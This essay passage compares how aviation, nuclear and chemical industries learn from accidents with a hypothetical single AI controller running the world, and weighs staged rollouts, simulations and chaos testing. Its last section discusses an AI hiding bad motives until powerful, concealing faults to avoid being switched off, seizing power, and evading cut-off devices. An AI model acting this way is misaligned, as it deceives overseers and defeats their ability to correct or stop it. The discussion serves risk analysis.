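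The Virginia crash shows how a report can prevent an accident, but it is hard to say how much reporting lowered the overall accident rate, because other things improved at the same time. After the same crash, for example, the regulator required airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the plane is too close to the ground.

Aviation also still misses many lessons from its accidents. IATA's safety director estimates that only about half of investigated accidents get a final report, according to Airways' *IATA Raises Concern Over Missing Accident Reports* (2026). The industry complains that this limits its chances to improve safety (Ryan, *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports*, 2026).

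Other industries have been more secretive. Perrow once attended a West German and American conference on the safety of chemical plants. Only one of the invited American representatives came, and he used his holiday to attend. Companies told Perrow that they did not want to discuss embarrassing problems in public.

A single controller would have no competitors to hide its mistakes from and no staff who feared punishment for reporting them. It could apply what it learned in one place everywhere else the same day. It could also keep every accident report for as long as it ran. By contrast, the engineer whose chemical plant overheated during a start-up expected his colleagues to avoid repeating the mistake while it was fresh in their minds, but thought the knowledge would fade as people left.

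Sharing lessons this well also spreads wrong ones, like the rule about the pressurizer that misled the operators at Three Mile Island. If one airline draws a false conclusion from an incident, others may continue as before, and comparing their records will eventually show which was right. A controller that changed its practice everywhere at once would have nothing to compare the results with.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

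If accidents come mainly from lessons that never reached the right people, a controller that shared every lesson would prevent most of them. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2001) argues that Three Mile Island, Perrow's chief example, was not a normal accident, and that failures of management, especially in passing on information, readily explain it. He thinks such explanations fit a wide variety of disasters, whereas Perrow's theory fits relatively few. He also points out that blaming management shifts blame away from the operators, as Perrow wanted, just as well as Perrow's theory does.

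The near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977 is the best evidence for Hopkins's view. The American Nuclear Society's *Correcting History Can Be an Uphill Battle* calls it virtually identical to the start of the accident at Three Mile Island. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes how Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, suddenly realised what was happening and acted in time. He later spent much of 35 years studying why the Three Mile Island crew did not, and concluded that they had done exactly what they were trained to do.

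The builder of both reactors had plenty of opportunity to change that training. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the same type of valve had stuck open nine times at its plants, and the company had not told its customers. Its own engineer's warning after Davis-Besse came 13 months before the accident. At Three Mile Island, the people who screened reports from other plants had no background in nuclear power, and the training department held only one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

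Perrow answers that warnings stand out only in hindsight. That is a reasonable defence of someone who overlooked a single odd report, but it is weaker here, because the fault kept recurring and engineers had explained in writing why it would mislead the operators. Hopkins seems right about this accident. A controller that read every report and rewrote every manual would very probably have prevented it.

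But it would have prevented the second event of its kind, by learning from the first. The crew at Davis-Besse had no earlier event to learn from. They avoided a meltdown partly because Derivan worked out the problem and partly because their reactor was running at low power. If the first plant to have this fault had been running at full power, the industry would have had its meltdown without a warning. Hopkins's argument therefore applies to a world under one controller only if a fault can first occur there without causing a disaster, and so serve as a warning.

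### Learning when there is only one world

Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and when a plane crashes, the rest can benefit from the investigation. A world run as one operation is a single case. If it ran for 100 years without a serious accident, that record alone would show with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly risk was below about 3 percent. If the world consisted of ten separate regions, the same accident-free century would provide 1,000 years of experience, enough to show with the same confidence that the yearly risk in a region was below about 0.3 percent.

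With no other worlds to experiment on, the controller could run trials in separate regions, but these would miss faults that arise only when every region does the same thing. For instance, a region might close its spare power stations and have no trouble for years because its neighbours can send it electricity. If the controller then closed the spare stations everywhere, no neighbour would have spare electricity to send.

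Making a change in stages catches some of these faults, because the number of regions with the change rises gradually. How many regions a hidden flaw reaches depends on how long it takes to appear compared with the wait between stages. With ten regions, changed one at a time:

| Time until the flaw appears in the first region | Regions affected if the wait is one month | Regions affected if the wait is one year |
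|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 months | 4 | 1 |
| 5.5 years | 10 | 6 |
| 19 years | 10 | 10 |

The last row matches the Aloha Airlines fuselage. To confine a flaw that slow to one region, the controller would have to wait 19 years at each stage, and the tenth region would get the change after 171 years. People would rightly object to waiting that long for a better medicine. The controller could reserve long waits for changes that would be hard to reverse and make the rest quickly, but it would have to know which changes would be hard to reverse.

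Greater speed helps a controller little when a trial depends on slow processes, such as metal corroding or children growing up. The controller can study the results in a moment, but it cannot speed up the processes themselves except in a simulation.

A simulation is fast and harmless, but it leaves out whatever its designers did not know about, so it is more useful for practising the response to a surprise than for discovering one. The controller could remove parts of a simulated world at random, without asking how they might be lost, and see whether the rest recovered. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on accidents in thoroughly tested systems, takes a similar view of formal risk analysis, emphasizing repeating the analysis over the resulting numbers.

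Engineers also cause failures in real equipment on purpose. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to respond. This gives a very reliable system the small failures it would otherwise lack. A controller could similarly disconnect a region from the centre for a day each year. This would show which of the region's services still needed the centre, and the damage would be small if the controller could reconnect the region at any moment. Such exercises do some harm, and they would be harder to justify in a hospital than on a video service. They would also test only how well the regions coped without the controller, not whether the controller's decisions were sound.

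### First critical tries

Some errors may be so large that nobody is left to learn from them. Writers on AI safety often say that people will have to align a very powerful AI's goals with their own on the "first critical try". *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), examines what this means. It discusses an AI that might deliberately seize power, but much of its analysis also applies to accidents.

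He first points out that critical tries are common. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water relies on it not being poisoned, and would not get to learn from the mistake if it were. Nobody worries about this, because the water is very unlikely to be poisoned. A critical try is alarming only when failure is reasonably likely.

People also sometimes succeed at something difficult on the first try. They did so with the moon landing by practising in similar but less dangerous situations. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface and came back. Three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967, but the programme survived and corrected the faults that the fire exposed.

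Carlsmith's real worry is that people may be unable to learn enough from lower-stakes cases. This is a particular risk with AI, because a system with bad motives might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. A physical fault such as corrosion does not change because someone is inspecting it, so smaller trials could teach people more about a controller's technical faults than about its motives. But the controller might have a reason to conceal a fault, for example if reporting it meant that people would switch it off.

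Carlsmith mainly recommends avoiding the critical try, by making sure that no single AI system is ever able to take over the world. The rest of the world should stay strong enough to resist any one system. A world run by an integrated controller lacks this protection, because the controller already runs everything. People and machines outside the controller would also help after an accident, because they could stop a failing controller and restart what it had been running.

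He adds that people might not know when the first critical try was happening. A world would probably come under one controller gradually, as one industry or country after another joined because the arrangement had worked well so far. At some point, no independent system large enough to rescue the rest would remain, though nobody might have decided this on any particular day. There could also be more than one critical try, because each time the controller replaced itself with a more capable version, the world would again be relying on a system that had never run one.

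Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy closer to Wildavsky's resilience. Developers would accept that they might build a misaligned model, and give priority to safeguards that let them notice and correct it. With an integrated controller, part of the problem would remain, because the safeguards would have to work the first time they were really needed. But engineers could rehearse a safeguard much more easily than they could rehearse running a whole world. They could test a device for cutting off the controller hundreds of times on a small copy with a deliberate fault. The test would be less informative if the full controller was clever enough to get round a device that the copy could not.

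The time between failures also matters. Carlsmith considers several AI systems that each try to gain power without coordinating. If the attempts come six months apart, people can deal with the first before the second begins, but they may not have time if the gap is a few days. Similarly, if regions share a hidden fault but fail a year apart, the first failure is a warning for the rest. But if a date or an order that reaches them all together triggers the fault, they fail at once. A controller could spread this risk over time by staggering maintenance and changes across regions, even where a common schedule would be cheaper.

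The step-by-step approach that worked for the moon landing would mean joining two regions first, then three, with a long wait each time. Until the last step, some part of the world would still run separately and could help if the rest failed. There is no safer way to practise the last step, because it removes the only region still outside the system. With ten regions of equal size, stopping at nine would leave a tenth of the world without the benefits of joining, but the tenth region could be compared with the other nine and could help them if they failed.
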